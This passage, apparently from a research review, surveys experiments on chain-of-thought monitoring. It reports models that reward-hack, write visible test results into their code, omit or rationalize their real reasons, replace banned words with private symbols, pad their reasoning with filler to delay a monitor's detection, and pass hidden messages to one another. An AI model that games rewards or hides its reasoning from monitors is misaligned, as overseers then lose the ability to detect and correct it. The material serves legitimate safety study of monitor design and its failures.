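Baker and colleagues expect complicated cheats to be harder to conceal because the agent needs to plan them in writing. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, similarly describes the CoT as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory. If the agent still writes out the plan but disguises it, each additional step gives the monitor another chance to notice. On this view, the agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment hid so much of its cheating because rigging a test to pass takes a couple of lines and hardly any thought.

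Some evidence from models not trained for the purpose points the same way. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot gave hints to 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but when a hint required computation, the rate of unacknowledged use was close to the baseline. This evidence is about default behavior, which a penalty gives a model a reason to override, and Baker and colleagues did not run their experiment with a hard cheat.

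A monitor may also be unreliable when a behaviour is too difficult for the model to carry out without its CoT. Bürger and colleagues found that monitoring sometimes failed in such cases, so post-hoc rationalization cannot explain every failure. They studied only benign behaviours and do not know what caused the failures. Their result does not show whether a model that has to write out a dangerous plan would write it in a way that a monitor recognizes.

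### The recommendation and its cost

Baker and colleagues recommend that developers not apply strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models, at least until researchers understand its effects better. A developer who follows this advice can still read the CoT but has to give up using it as a training target. They call this sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

The penalized agent solved more tasks honestly, so a developer who forgoes the penalty also forgoes that improvement. OpenAI judged the improvement too small to justify losing an effective monitor. That judgment seems right for this experiment, where the monitor lost almost all its ability to catch cheating, but it would be less clear for a penalty that greatly reduced cheating and only slightly damaged the monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* allows for that case. It says that supervising the reasoning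 process might substantially improve a model's alignment, and that a firm commitment never to do so could rule out useful safety methods.

An unsupervised CoT may also contain material a company does not want to show its customers. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarize or clean the text before users see it, which leaves the original intact for the monitor. If companies showed the raw text instead, complaints and legal worries could push them to train it to look safe. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes no recommendation on whether to show the raw text.

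A third drawback is the need for more computing power. Since larger models need to write less, a developer who wants readable reasoning may prefer a smaller one that writes more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured this trade-off. The researchers trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, used RL to train them all on the same tasks, and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. They then compared how easy the models were to monitor at equal levels of capability. A developer could often replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model was much easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, but needed more compute to produce an answer. The size of the trade-off is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, one of the medium-sized models did not fit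 the trend, and they measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding. They also did not count the extra time users would spend waiting.

Leaving the CoT unpenalized does not guarantee readable reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models on flawed rewards with no penalty on the CoT, and their monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking runs on average. However, OpenAI found that RL did not materially reduce monitorability in two of its own frontier training runs, and that monitorability rose in the early steps.

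The advice has also been hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the CoT in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, against the company's own policy. It found no clear loss of monitorability. Anthropic made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error exposed about 8% of CoTs to the reward function and went unnoticed through several models.

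The effect of accidentally grading a model's CoT depends on how much pressure it takes to change what the model writes, and Baker and colleagues tested only a strong, deliberate penalty. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, assessed OpenAI's evidence on accidental grading in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models. OpenAI had shown that seeing the CoT did not measurably change the graders' scores, and that the models' overall monitorability stayed fairly constant.

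The remaining concern is that a model could learn to omit one specific kind of statement. If it mentioned a misaligned goal in one CoT in a thousand, and the grader penalized it only in those cases, then over a long enough training run it could learn to leave out those mentions while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. An average monitorability score would barely change. Redwood Research tentatively estimates a 3% probability that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying content. Its reviewer adds that an affected model would probably still reveal a harmful action in its CoT when attempting it. Developers would lose the earlier warning they get when a model mentions the goal before acting on it.

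## Other training experiments, including those in which encoding appeared

Baker and colleagues could not tell whether their agent had left its plan unwritten or had written it in a form that GPT-4o missed. Other training experiments provide better evidence on this question because the researchers chose simpler tasks, changed the reward while keeping the task fixed, or measured how much the model depended on its own text. Encoding appeared in some of them, mostly where the setup made leaving the reasoning unwritten a poor option.

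### Substitutes for banned words

The most direct evidence for encoding comes from Skaf and colleagues, who used a list of forbidden strings as the monitor. They trained models to multiply two numbers, follow a coin through a series of flips, and answer questions about what the characters in a story believe and want. For each task, they penalized words the models would normally use in their reasoning, such as multiplication terms or the characters' names.

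The list in the multiplication task grew twice, from one symbol to seven strings and then to about 70. Each time, a 3-billion-parameter model found another way to write the same operation. In the coin task, the model settled on arbitrary letters for the two sides, and the letters differed from run to run.

In the story task, Skaf and colleagues kept some names out of training and tested a 7-billion-parameter model on them every 96 steps to see whether it would replace those names too. It started doing so almost as soon as the penalty began, so it had learned to replace names in general and had not just memorized a set of replacements. It still wrote some names openly, at a rate that levelled off well above zero.

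Only the coin task included a direct test of whether the model relied on the substitutes. The researchers prefilled the model's reasoning with a line that recorded the first flip in one of the model's own symbols, regardless of how the coin had landed. Accuracy fell from 98% to 56% with one symbol and 55% with the other, but stayed at 98% when the same opening contained no symbol. The inserted symbol would be right about half the time by chance, so a model that relied on it completely would score about 50%. The scores near that level show that the model relied heavily on its symbols. The evidence for the story task is indirect. Accuracy dipped when the model nearly stopped using names, then recovered as it learned to use stand-ins.

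Schulz and colleagues nevertheless say that this reasoning "stays legible". The model still worked through the flips one at a time, in order, but wrote an unfamiliar letter in place of "heads" or "tails". A person can work out what the letter stands for. They also point out that a network can in principle track a coin like this without writing anything down, so a more capable model might not have needed the letters.

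The training setup matters even more for the question of which route comes first, because it discouraged omission. In the multiplication and coin tasks, the reward included a penalty of 2 for any response of 30 tokens or fewer, while a correct answer earned 1. Skaf and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from escaping the monitor by dropping its reasoning. They also let the model learn the task before they introduced the word penalty, and kept its outputs unusually varied, because this seemed to make an encoding easier to discover. Even with this help, only one of three coin runs converged in six hours. In terms of the earlier growth rule, they had lowered the reward for omission and raised the starting frequency of encoding. Their result shows that a model can learn substitutions under those conditions, but not that it would have learned to substitute words rather than omit its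 reasoning without this help.

### Hidden messages between models

In 2024, Mathew and colleagues reported in *Hidden in Plain Text* that a flawed training reward could lead models to start passing hidden messages to each other without anyone intending it. Neither overseeing the models' outputs nor paraphrasing their messages fully stopped this. Paraphrasing changes wording and punctuation, so some of the hidden information was probably in the text's meaning.

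Schulz and colleagues count this as steganographic messaging that emerged from reinforcement learning against a monitor. They know of no earlier work that showed steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides the computation itself.

Communication between models also differs from a monitored CoT because a message fails its purpose if it omits information that the receiver needs and only the sender has. The test-editing agent has no such partner, so emergent messaging between models is weak evidence that it would use a code.

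### Code, mathematics and Lean

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained small open models on three tasks that each had a known flaw:

- In the code task, the model saw two tests that its program had to pass, and the researchers held back a third. It could cheat by writing code that fitted only the two visible tests.
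- In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The reward required only that the translation compile, so an empty statement would pass.

The monitor was a language model with 7 billion parameters, about the same size as the models it read. It was given the problem and the CoT but not the output. In one set of runs, the reward came from the flawed checker alone. In another, the model being trained also received an extra reward when the monitor judged its reasoning genuine. The final results were as follows.

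| Task | Cheating, task reward alone | Monitor accuracy, task reward alone | Cheating, monitor reward added | Monitor accuracy, monitor reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| Mathematics | 99% | 32% | 97% | 6% |
| Lean | 85% | 16% | 98% | 1% |

Monitor accuracy counts correct verdicts on both honest and dishonest answers, so it depends on how often the model cheats. In the code task with the monitor reward, the monitor scored 28%, the same as if it had called every answer genuine. In the Lean task under task reward alone, calling every answer genuine would have scored 15%, and the monitor scored 16%. The monitor was therefore almost useless on Lean even before the model was rewarded for fooling it, and the later drop to 1% mostly reflects the rise in cheating. The monitor reward harmed monitoring most in the code task, where the monitor had previously worked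 well.

The delay that Baker and colleagues observed also appeared in the code task. The model trained with the monitor reward cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to keep the cheating out of its reasoning, and cheating rose again.

In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the CoT read like a genuine attempt, often with correct intermediate steps, but the output then exploited the flaw. A separate language model rated the final CoTs in all three tasks at least 3.9 out of 4 for legibility, which rules out an obvious cipher but not steganography.

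A better test is whether the text helped the model itself. Anwar and colleagues estimated how much information the CoT carried about the output. For each attempt, they calculated

log p(output | its own CoT) − log (average p(output | CoT) over 16 attempts at the same problem).

These probabilities came from the model being trained. If it had hidden instructions for the cheat in its CoT, it should have been able to decode them. Its output should then have been more probable after that CoT than after the others, even though the monitor detected nothing.

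In the mathematics task with the monitor reward, the estimate was −0.160, compared with −0.011 for a model trained on the true reward. The output was, if anything, less likely given the reasoning that preceded it, as one would expect if the model works towards the right answer in its reasoning and then submits a negative number. In the code task, the estimate was 0.004, compared with 0.015 for the honestly trained model. A cheat identical in every attempt would also score close to zero, because any CoT would predict it equally well, but such a cheat needs no hidden instructions. On Lean, the estimates were 0.023 and 0.019, too close to be conclusive.

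These measurements make encoding an unlikely explanation in the mathematics and code tasks. They also fit the theoretical argument, since all three cheats are so simple that a hidden plan would have added nothing. The researchers helped the models discover the cheats, by fine-tuning the code model on a few examples and by hinting at the flaw in the mathematics prompt, but gave them no comparable help with concealment.

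Anwar and colleagues then rewarded the model for making its CoT more informative about its output. With the monitor reward still in place, monitor accuracy ended at 89% for code, 94% for mathematics and 51% for Lean, and cheating fell to 12%, 1% and 26% respectively. The model could in principle earn this extra reward with a private encoding, because the reward depended on the model's own reading of the CoT.

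In the follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to close that loophole. They started with a code model that cheated on 86.3% of problems, while the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. They again rewarded informative reasoning, but limited how far training could change the outputs that followed any given CoT. Giving old words a new private meaning would change those outputs and so count against the limit. Cheating fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of what remained, with false alarms on 3.9% of the other answers. Without the limit, it caught 54.5% but raised false alarms on 20.1%. Training can therefore undo some of the damage, although with the limit the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

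### A task designed to favour encoding

Anwar and colleagues also designed a task to push a model into reasoning that the monitor could not decode. The model had to solve a simple equation with one unknown, and the monitor read its CoT and predicted whether the answer would be right. The model earned reward for answering correctly and for making the monitor predict a wrong answer. A 3-billion-parameter model needed written reasoning to solve these equations, so omitting it would have lowered the model's accuracy.

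The model mostly left steps out anyway. With only the task reward, it wrote about 150 tokens and solved nearly every equation. When it was also rewarded for misleading the monitor, it wrote about 100 tokens and did some of the arithmetic without writing it down. The monitor rejected almost every CoT, but the model's accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points, to just under 60%. Using a code instead of leaving steps out could have kept both rewards.

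The researchers then added the reward for informative reasoning, which made omission less attractive still. A working code would now have earned all three rewards. Five runs turned out in three different ways:

- One run gave up on misleading the monitor. Its reasoning grew to about 400 tokens, all of it readable, and its accuracy was almost perfect.
- Three runs combined omission with what Anwar and colleagues call a weak form of steganography, and partly succeeded at both aims.
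- One run turned to heavily encoded reasoning. The monitor rejected nearly all of it, and by the researchers' estimate it was the most informative text of any run, but the model could no longer solve the equations.

The run in which the model encoded heavily also used a different monitor prompt, which told the monitor to accept reasoning with missing steps. Omission no longer worked reliably, and the model tried something else. This is some of the best evidence that blocking omission can lead to encoding, but it comes from one run of one small model, and the encoding did not help with the task.

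On the original version, a model with 7 billion parameters misled the monitor almost every time without the smaller model's large loss of accuracy. This matches the earlier argument that larger models lose less by leaving steps unwritten. It also shows that a task can stop being a test of encoding when the model is only about twice as large, since the larger model needed much less written reasoning to solve the same equations.

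The results for this task include only runs in which the model kept to the required format. In some of the excluded runs, the model put reasoning outside the section that the monitor read, which also makes a CoT look incomplete without any encoding.

In another experiment, where encoded reasoning would have earned the highest reward, the models instead kept their reasoning readable and the monitor misjudged it.

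### Generic planning before the same cheat

A monitor can track when a model settles on its answer instead of judging what the text says. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) penalized a model for settling too early. The task was another set of Python problems, with one visible test and two hidden ones. The usual cheat was to write the visible test's expected result directly into the program. A model can decide to do that as soon as it sees the test, so an early decision should be a warning sign.

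To measure this, Zhou and Tao cut off the reasoning partway, had the model write four programs from that point, and counted how many matched its final program. One version of the monitor used five cuts, and another used a single cut a quarter of the way through. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times with each version, changing only the random seed.

In all six monitored runs, the median monitor score at the end was zero, but the rate of cheating ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. The rates were 15.6%, 93.8% and 88.3% in the three runs with five cuts, and 93.0%, 13.3% and 9.4% in the three with one cut. A run without a monitor reached 98.4%. A developer who looked only at the median score could not have told the best run from the worst. The mean was no more helpful, since the one-cut run that cheated most had a lower mean score than the other two.

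In the runs that cheated most, the reasoning opened with generic planning. In one run, all 128 final samples began with nearly the same sentence about reading the test carefully, and 119 of the 120 cheating programs contained the expected result. In another, 123 of 128 samples began with a plan to proceed in several steps. This filler postponed the decision to cheat until after the cut, so the cheating did not need to change.

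The penalty made this easy because it applied only when an attempt settled on its answer earlier than the average of its group of eight, so a group in which every attempt delayed equally was not penalized. The format also required at least 40 words of reasoning, which left room for the filler.

This is good evidence that a low monitor score can hide almost any amount of cheating, but weaker evidence about the choice between omission and encoding. The model itself wrote the trial programs, so if it had encoded its plan before the cut and could read its own encoding, the trial programs would have matched the final one and the penalty would have applied as usual. Encoding offered no advantage over stating the plan openly, so its absence is unsurprising.

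In the low-cheating runs, between 70% and 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs that cheated most. But the low-cheating runs might also have begun cheating almost constantly if training had lasted longer than 120 steps, since one of the other runs did not do so until step 96.

### Concealment without a monitor in training

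The Lean and mathematics results raise the possibility that a monitor's penalty is not the main cause of uninformative reasoning. Yan and Hewitt tested this by training pairs of models from the same starting point, one on the true reward and one on a flawed reward, with no penalty on the CoT of either. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people had rated equally good, and the flawed reward favoured whichever came from a particular company's model. In the third, a coding task, the flawed reward went to programs that passed some but not all of the tests.

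The models with the flawed reward cheated 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others. In the word-limit task, a model could write three times the permitted length after a CoT that was mainly about staying within the limit. In the coding task, the reasoning sometimes collapsed instead. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models reason about what the prompt says while training adjusts their outputs to what the reward favours. Nothing in the training leads the model to write about the reward.

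They tested that idea by having a language model infer from training samples what the reward favoured, then adding its description to the prompt during training. The models began to mention the rewarded behaviour in their reasoning, and monitorability improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The models could evidently have written about the cheat all along, which suggests that their original reasoning omitted it out of habit rather than encoding it.

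Rationalization can also grow when no monitor penalizes the reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests, or to favour one kind of choice, such as risky options over safe ones. They then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training progressed, the model increasingly ignored the principles while arguing that its answers followed them. In one case, it justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the resulting anger would raise awareness of racism.

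A larger language model graded, on a five-point scale, how far each CoT was genuine reasoning rather than an effort to justify a desired conclusion. In a sample of 50, its grade was within one point of a human's 46 times. One weakness is that, in most settings, the prompt had the model being studied name the answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which may lead it to make excuses. When the researchers only told the model to follow the principles, rationalization still usually increased, but less smoothly.

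In both experiments, uninformative reasoning appeared even though nobody had rewarded the model for hiding anything. This supports the theoretical argument's assumption that omission and excuses are common from the start.

### Whether a stronger monitor would bring out encoding

Most of the monitors used to train these models were weak. Skaf and colleagues used a list of strings, Anwar and colleagues used a small language model, and Zhou and Tao used a measure that filler could satisfy. Some researchers therefore object that the results reflect the monitors more than the models. Training reinforces whatever gets past the monitor in use, so training against a weak monitor tends to produce only simple evasions. If a monitor were good enough to catch rationalization and omission, encoding might be the only evasion that still worked.

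Two of the experiments give this objection some support, because blocking an easy method led the model towards a less obvious one. When Skaf and colleagues lengthened their list of banned strings, the model moved from an ordinary synonym to a symbol that most readers would never think to ban. When Anwar and colleagues had their monitor accept missing steps, the model turned to heavy encoding in one run.

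Even strong monitors have weaknesses that training can exploit. A language model's abilities are uneven, so a monitor that outperforms people in most respects may still misjudge certain texts, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such texts. Companies have tried for years to make their models hard to manipulate, with limited success. Cost may also keep them from using their best models as monitors during training. Howe and Carroll note that developers commonly monitor large models with much smaller ones.

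Howe and Carroll's results show how much monitor strength can matter. They counted the cases in which a monitor caught a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answer after also reading the reasoning. With a monitor the same size as the trained model, these cases became more common during training. With a more capable monitor, there were at most two among about 60 examples at any point in training. Neither monitor's verdicts affected the reward, so the results show that a stronger monitor is rarely misled by excuses a model produces by default, but not that it would resist excuses that training had selected to fool it.

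The 7-billion-parameter model in the equation task is a better test of the reply, because it was trained against its monitor. Anwar and colleagues gave that monitor the same instruction to accept missing steps. With this instruction, the model took much longer to mislead the monitor, but eventually did so 90% of the time.

The objection applies to some routes more than others. A better monitor is more likely to see through an excuse or notice a careless hint, so it can flag more of the text that contains evidence, but it has no advantage when the text contains none. Yan and Hewitt used a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and it still missed most of the cheating because the reasoning was about the stated task. To discourage omission, a monitor would have to treat gaps in the reasoning as suspicious, which would also penalize honest answers that needed little reasoning.

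A stronger monitor is therefore most likely to lead to encoding when the model needs to plan its cheating in writing and the monitor penalizes missing steps. Even then, the model might instead learn to do the task honestly or to exploit the monitor's remaining weaknesses. An experiment could test this by training models against progressively stronger monitors on a task that requires a long plan. If the objection is right, encoding should become more common as the monitor improves, whereas the reply implies that models would keep finding new kinds of readable text that the monitor misjudges.

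The experiments compare as follows.

| Experiment | Task | Monitor during training | Reward | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skaf and colleagues | Multiplication, coin flips, story questions | List of banned strings | Correct answers, minus a penalty for banned strings; two tasks also penalized very short responses | Step-by-step reasoning with substitutes for the banned words, load-bearing in the coin task |
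| Mathew and colleagues | Communication between models | Oversight of the models' outputs | Flawed reward that made secret communication worthwhile | Hidden messages, which paraphrasing did not fully stop |
| Anwar and colleagues, main tasks | Code, mathematics, Lean statements | Small language model that read the CoT | Passing a flawed checker, with or without a reward for the monitor's approval | Genuine-looking reasoning followed by a cheat |
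| Anwar and colleagues, equations | Equations with one unknown | Small language model that predicted whether the answer would be right | Correct answers and a misled monitor; some runs added a reward for informative text | Missing steps by default; one run encoded heavily and failed the task |
| Zhou and Tao | Python problems | Measure of how early the model settled on its answer | Passing a visible test, minus a penalty for settling early | Generic planning in the runs that cheated most |
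| Yan and Hewitt | Word limits, comparing responses, code | None | Flawed reward on the output only | Reasoning about the stated task, or very little reasoning |
| Howe and Carroll | Harmful requests, choices about risk and delay | None | Behaviour that later instructions forbade | Excuses for ignoring the instructions |

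## Omission and rationalization in models not trained against a monitor

The worked example for the growth rule assumed that silent cheating made up 5% of the agent's samples before training began. The case for omission coming first depends on that assumption being roughly right. Several research groups have measured how often models leave out or disguise the reasons for their answers when nobody has penalized their reasoning.

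Silent cheating is hard to count directly, so many of these studies use a proxy. Researchers add a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, select the cases where the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

### Hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added text that suggested an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the models' answers shifted significantly, but their reasoning did not mention the suggestion. The models gave other reasons for the suggested answers, so they both omitted the real influence and rationalized the result.

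In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic studied CoT faithfulness in models trained to reason, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Howe and Carroll cite the study as evidence that such training does not reliably make a CoT more faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports that some reasoning models have written that they saw no hint in a question while demonstrably using one.

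*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model's answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of them, but the final answer did so in only about 33%. A CoT monitor would therefore find no mention of the hint in about 12% of cases, while someone who read only the answers would find none in about two thirds. The 12% may understate how often the reasoning fails to disclose the hint's influence, because the count relied on keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

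OpenAI offers an explanation that would fit this gap, which is that developers train answers to be helpful and harmless, whereas outcome-based RL leaves the CoT as a private space where the model can write anything without penalty. If that is right, the answers give a rough idea of what happens to text when training rewards how it looks. Part of the gap probably exists simply because answers are short and users rarely ask for a list of influences.

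*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that hints changed the answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models between 20.2% (MiniMax-M2.5) and 44.6% (Qwen3.5-27B) of the time, averaged over six types of hint. If the reasoning leaves out the hint in 12% of those cases, unmentioned influence appears in roughly 2.5% to 5.5% of hinted questions. This estimate combines two separate studies, and following a hint is not the same as cheating. Still, it is close to the invented 5%, and even a large error would leave it far above the one-in-a-billion figure for encoding.

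Whether a model follows a hint also depends on the type of question. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), models often kept their original answer to an algebra problem despite a hint, but they were much more likely to follow the hint on commonsense questions. This is consistent with the idea that a written calculation makes a different answer hard to justify, while a looser question leaves room to argue for either answer.

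### Ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization without planting anything in the prompt. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The second question in each pair reversed the first. For example, if the first asked whether film A came out later than film B, the second asked whether film B came out later than film A, so exactly one answer should be yes. Each model answered every question ten times.

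They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes, or towards no, on that whole type of question.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against the lean.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no when asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it dropped that argument and answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It gave this wrong answer in 63% of 200 attempts.

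| Model | Share of pairs with unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The pretrained Llama model's result is the most informative about starting frequency. This model was trained only to continue text, and it rationalized somewhat more often than a related instruction-trained model. That supports the theoretical argument's assumption that models learn to rationalize from the text they are trained on.

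The rates at the bottom of the table are less reassuring than they look. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% is two pairs, from runs with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, in which the model declined to answer 27% of the questions at least once. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, that figure fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no where it had previously said that it lacked the information. Ambiguous questions could also inflate the rates. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their question pairs remain ambiguous, which is more than the total rate of unfaithful pairs for several models.

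These percentages are also not comparable with the 12% for hints. The 12% is a share of the cases in which something had influenced the model, while the table gives shares of all question pairs, including the many in which the model had no bias toward either answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out an explanation other than rationalization, which is that a model might give contradictory answers because different wordings lead it to recall different facts. But in the median model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a switch of argument with no change in the facts, which differences in recall cannot explain. They also found that a model's internal activations partly reveal its lean towards yes or no before the reasoning starts.

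Researchers found something closer to omission in mathematics. On problems from the Putnam competition, models sometimes reached the right answer through a plainly illogical step that they did not acknowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, tried a single case, found that it failed, and then claimed to have ruled out all the others by careful examination. The stronger models classed such steps as illogical when shown them in their own work, so lack of mathematical understanding is not a good explanation. Reasoning models took these shortcuts less often than non-reasoning models from the same three developers. The researchers expect the shortcuts to persist in future models because RL with an automatic checker rewards only the final answer.

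### Excuses that a monitor can recognize

A monitor would see a short, orderly argument in either answer about the river and the salt flat, and could find the problem only by comparing the two. A good enough reader can detect other rationalizations from the text alone, and the experiment by Howe and Carroll is the best source on these.

The model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had learned to comply with harmful requests or to favour one kind of option, and then rationalized ignoring written principles that called for the opposite. Training used about 240 prompts per task. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training pushed it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest.

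Whether the researchers trained a model to prefer safe options or risky ones, it argued its way around principles that favoured the opposite. The same happened with immediate and delayed rewards. The conflict between training and instructions therefore seems to produce the excuses, whatever the conflict is about. This matters for developers who try to correct a bad habit in a finished model by adding a rule to the prompt.

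Howe and Carroll distinguish this "motivated reasoning" from unfaithfulness. A CoT could accurately record reasoning that was itself biased towards a conclusion. A careful reader can then see the bias in the text. For example, the reader may notice that the model has interpreted a principle as allowing something it obviously forbids.

More capable monitors are better at noticing rationalization. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the larger model whose grades closely matched a human's, was rarely misled. Llama 3 8B increasingly approved violations once it had read the excuses for them. It also graded the reasoning poorly, and the researchers disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts.

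Having a small monitor read everything and pass suspicious cases to a larger one could save money. Howe and Carroll point out that this fails when the small monitor accepts a model's rationalization, because it then doesn't pass the case on.

The larger model was also misled. In one case, the principles required the trained model to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but it recommended taking a smaller sum immediately. It justified this by reinterpreting a principle about helpfulness and adding that the money might not be needed in a year. Gemini gave this reasoning its best grade.

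A better monitor helps when a model's rationalization conflicts with something the monitor has access to, such as the written principles. It helps much less when each explanation is coherent and only a comparison with other runs would show that the stated reason was not the real one. To catch these cases, a developer has to vary the prompt and look for a pattern across answers.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on test sets of about 60 examples. Every example in their training data conflicted with the later principles. They think a leading company is unlikely to train only on conflicting examples, and they don't know whether a small share of them would have a proportionate effect. None of their tasks required a CoT, so the model was free to fill it with arguments.

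### How monitorability varies between models

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published 13 evaluations, run in 24 environments, that cover a wider range of behaviour than hints and yes-or-no questions. They test whether a monitor can detect an influence on the model's answer, the steps the model took, or a property of its output such as reward hacking.

The score, which the researchers call g-mean², is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. A monitor that catches 90% of the cases it should flag and wrongly flags 20% of the rest scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

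By this measure, most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and they were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, reading the CoT was much more effective than reading only actions and outputs. The comparison included three models from other developers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1.

The one exception was Scruples, where monitorability was very low. This evaluation tests whether the reasoning reveals sycophancy, meaning that the model changes a moral judgement to suit the user. The result fits the pattern in the hint studies, since it is easy to argue plausibly for either side of a moral question.

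OpenAI also asked the model follow-up questions about its earlier work, such as whether a hint had contributed to its answer. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the CoT the model wrote before replying, and less from the reply itself, so the models were more candid in their reasoning than with the user. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar result. Researchers inserted a passage into a model's reasoning telling it to omit an expected item from its response and giving a reason, sometimes a hateful one. The passages changed the responses, but the models did not disclose the passages' influence.

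The preliminary follow-up result suggests that in some cases the model still had access to the missing information but had not written it down. Such an omission is easier to repair than one where the model no longer has any record of why it acted.

### Control over the chain of thought

The models discussed so far left out reasoning or made excuses without being told to hide anything. A model might also conceal its reasoning on purpose after working out that a monitor is reading it, but it would need to control what it writes while it thinks.

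OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reports that 13 reasoning models had very little control over their CoT. The researchers paired problems from existing benchmarks with an instruction about the CoT, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lower case. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their CoT that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

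Larger models had slightly more control, but longer reasoning and RL training both reduced it. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during RL. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

This is good evidence against deliberate concealment, at least for those models. We can infer much less from it about habits that a model acquires in training. To follow an instruction about its CoT, a model has to depart from its usual way of reasoning until it finishes, whereas training changes the usual way of reasoning. Once a penalty has made an incriminating sentence improbable, the model leaves it out by default, without needing to control its reasoning. The agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment learned to hide its cheating without having to follow an instruction about its reasoning.

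*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that strong habits also account for part of the low scores. Two of the models studied began their reasoning with one of the same two words more than 99.99% of the time. Instructions to use an unusual format made suitable openings more likely, but their total probability stayed below 0.25%. Many of the control tests require the unusual format from the first word, so a model can fail them just because of how it habitually begins. The scores may therefore understate how much control a model has over the later parts of its reasoning, where it could leave out a motive without needing an unusual opening.

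The tests closest to omission ask a model to avoid a word or the first person. Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models and found that those better at one of these tasks tended to be better at the other (a rank correlation of 0.74). Success at either was mostly unrelated or negatively related to success at adding material or changing the style, with an average correlation of −0.29. On a physics test where the monitor had to identify the steps of a solution, models that were better at avoiding words were harder to monitor, while models that were better at the other tasks were easier to monitor. The split was less clear on other tests, and on Scruples every kind of control was associated with higher monitorability. Because they had only 12 models and noisy scores, the researchers treat the correlations as descriptive only. They also note that avoiding a word is very different from concealing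 a reason. Still, the result suggests that a developer could learn little about omission from a rise or fall in a single average score for control.

### GPT-6 Astra

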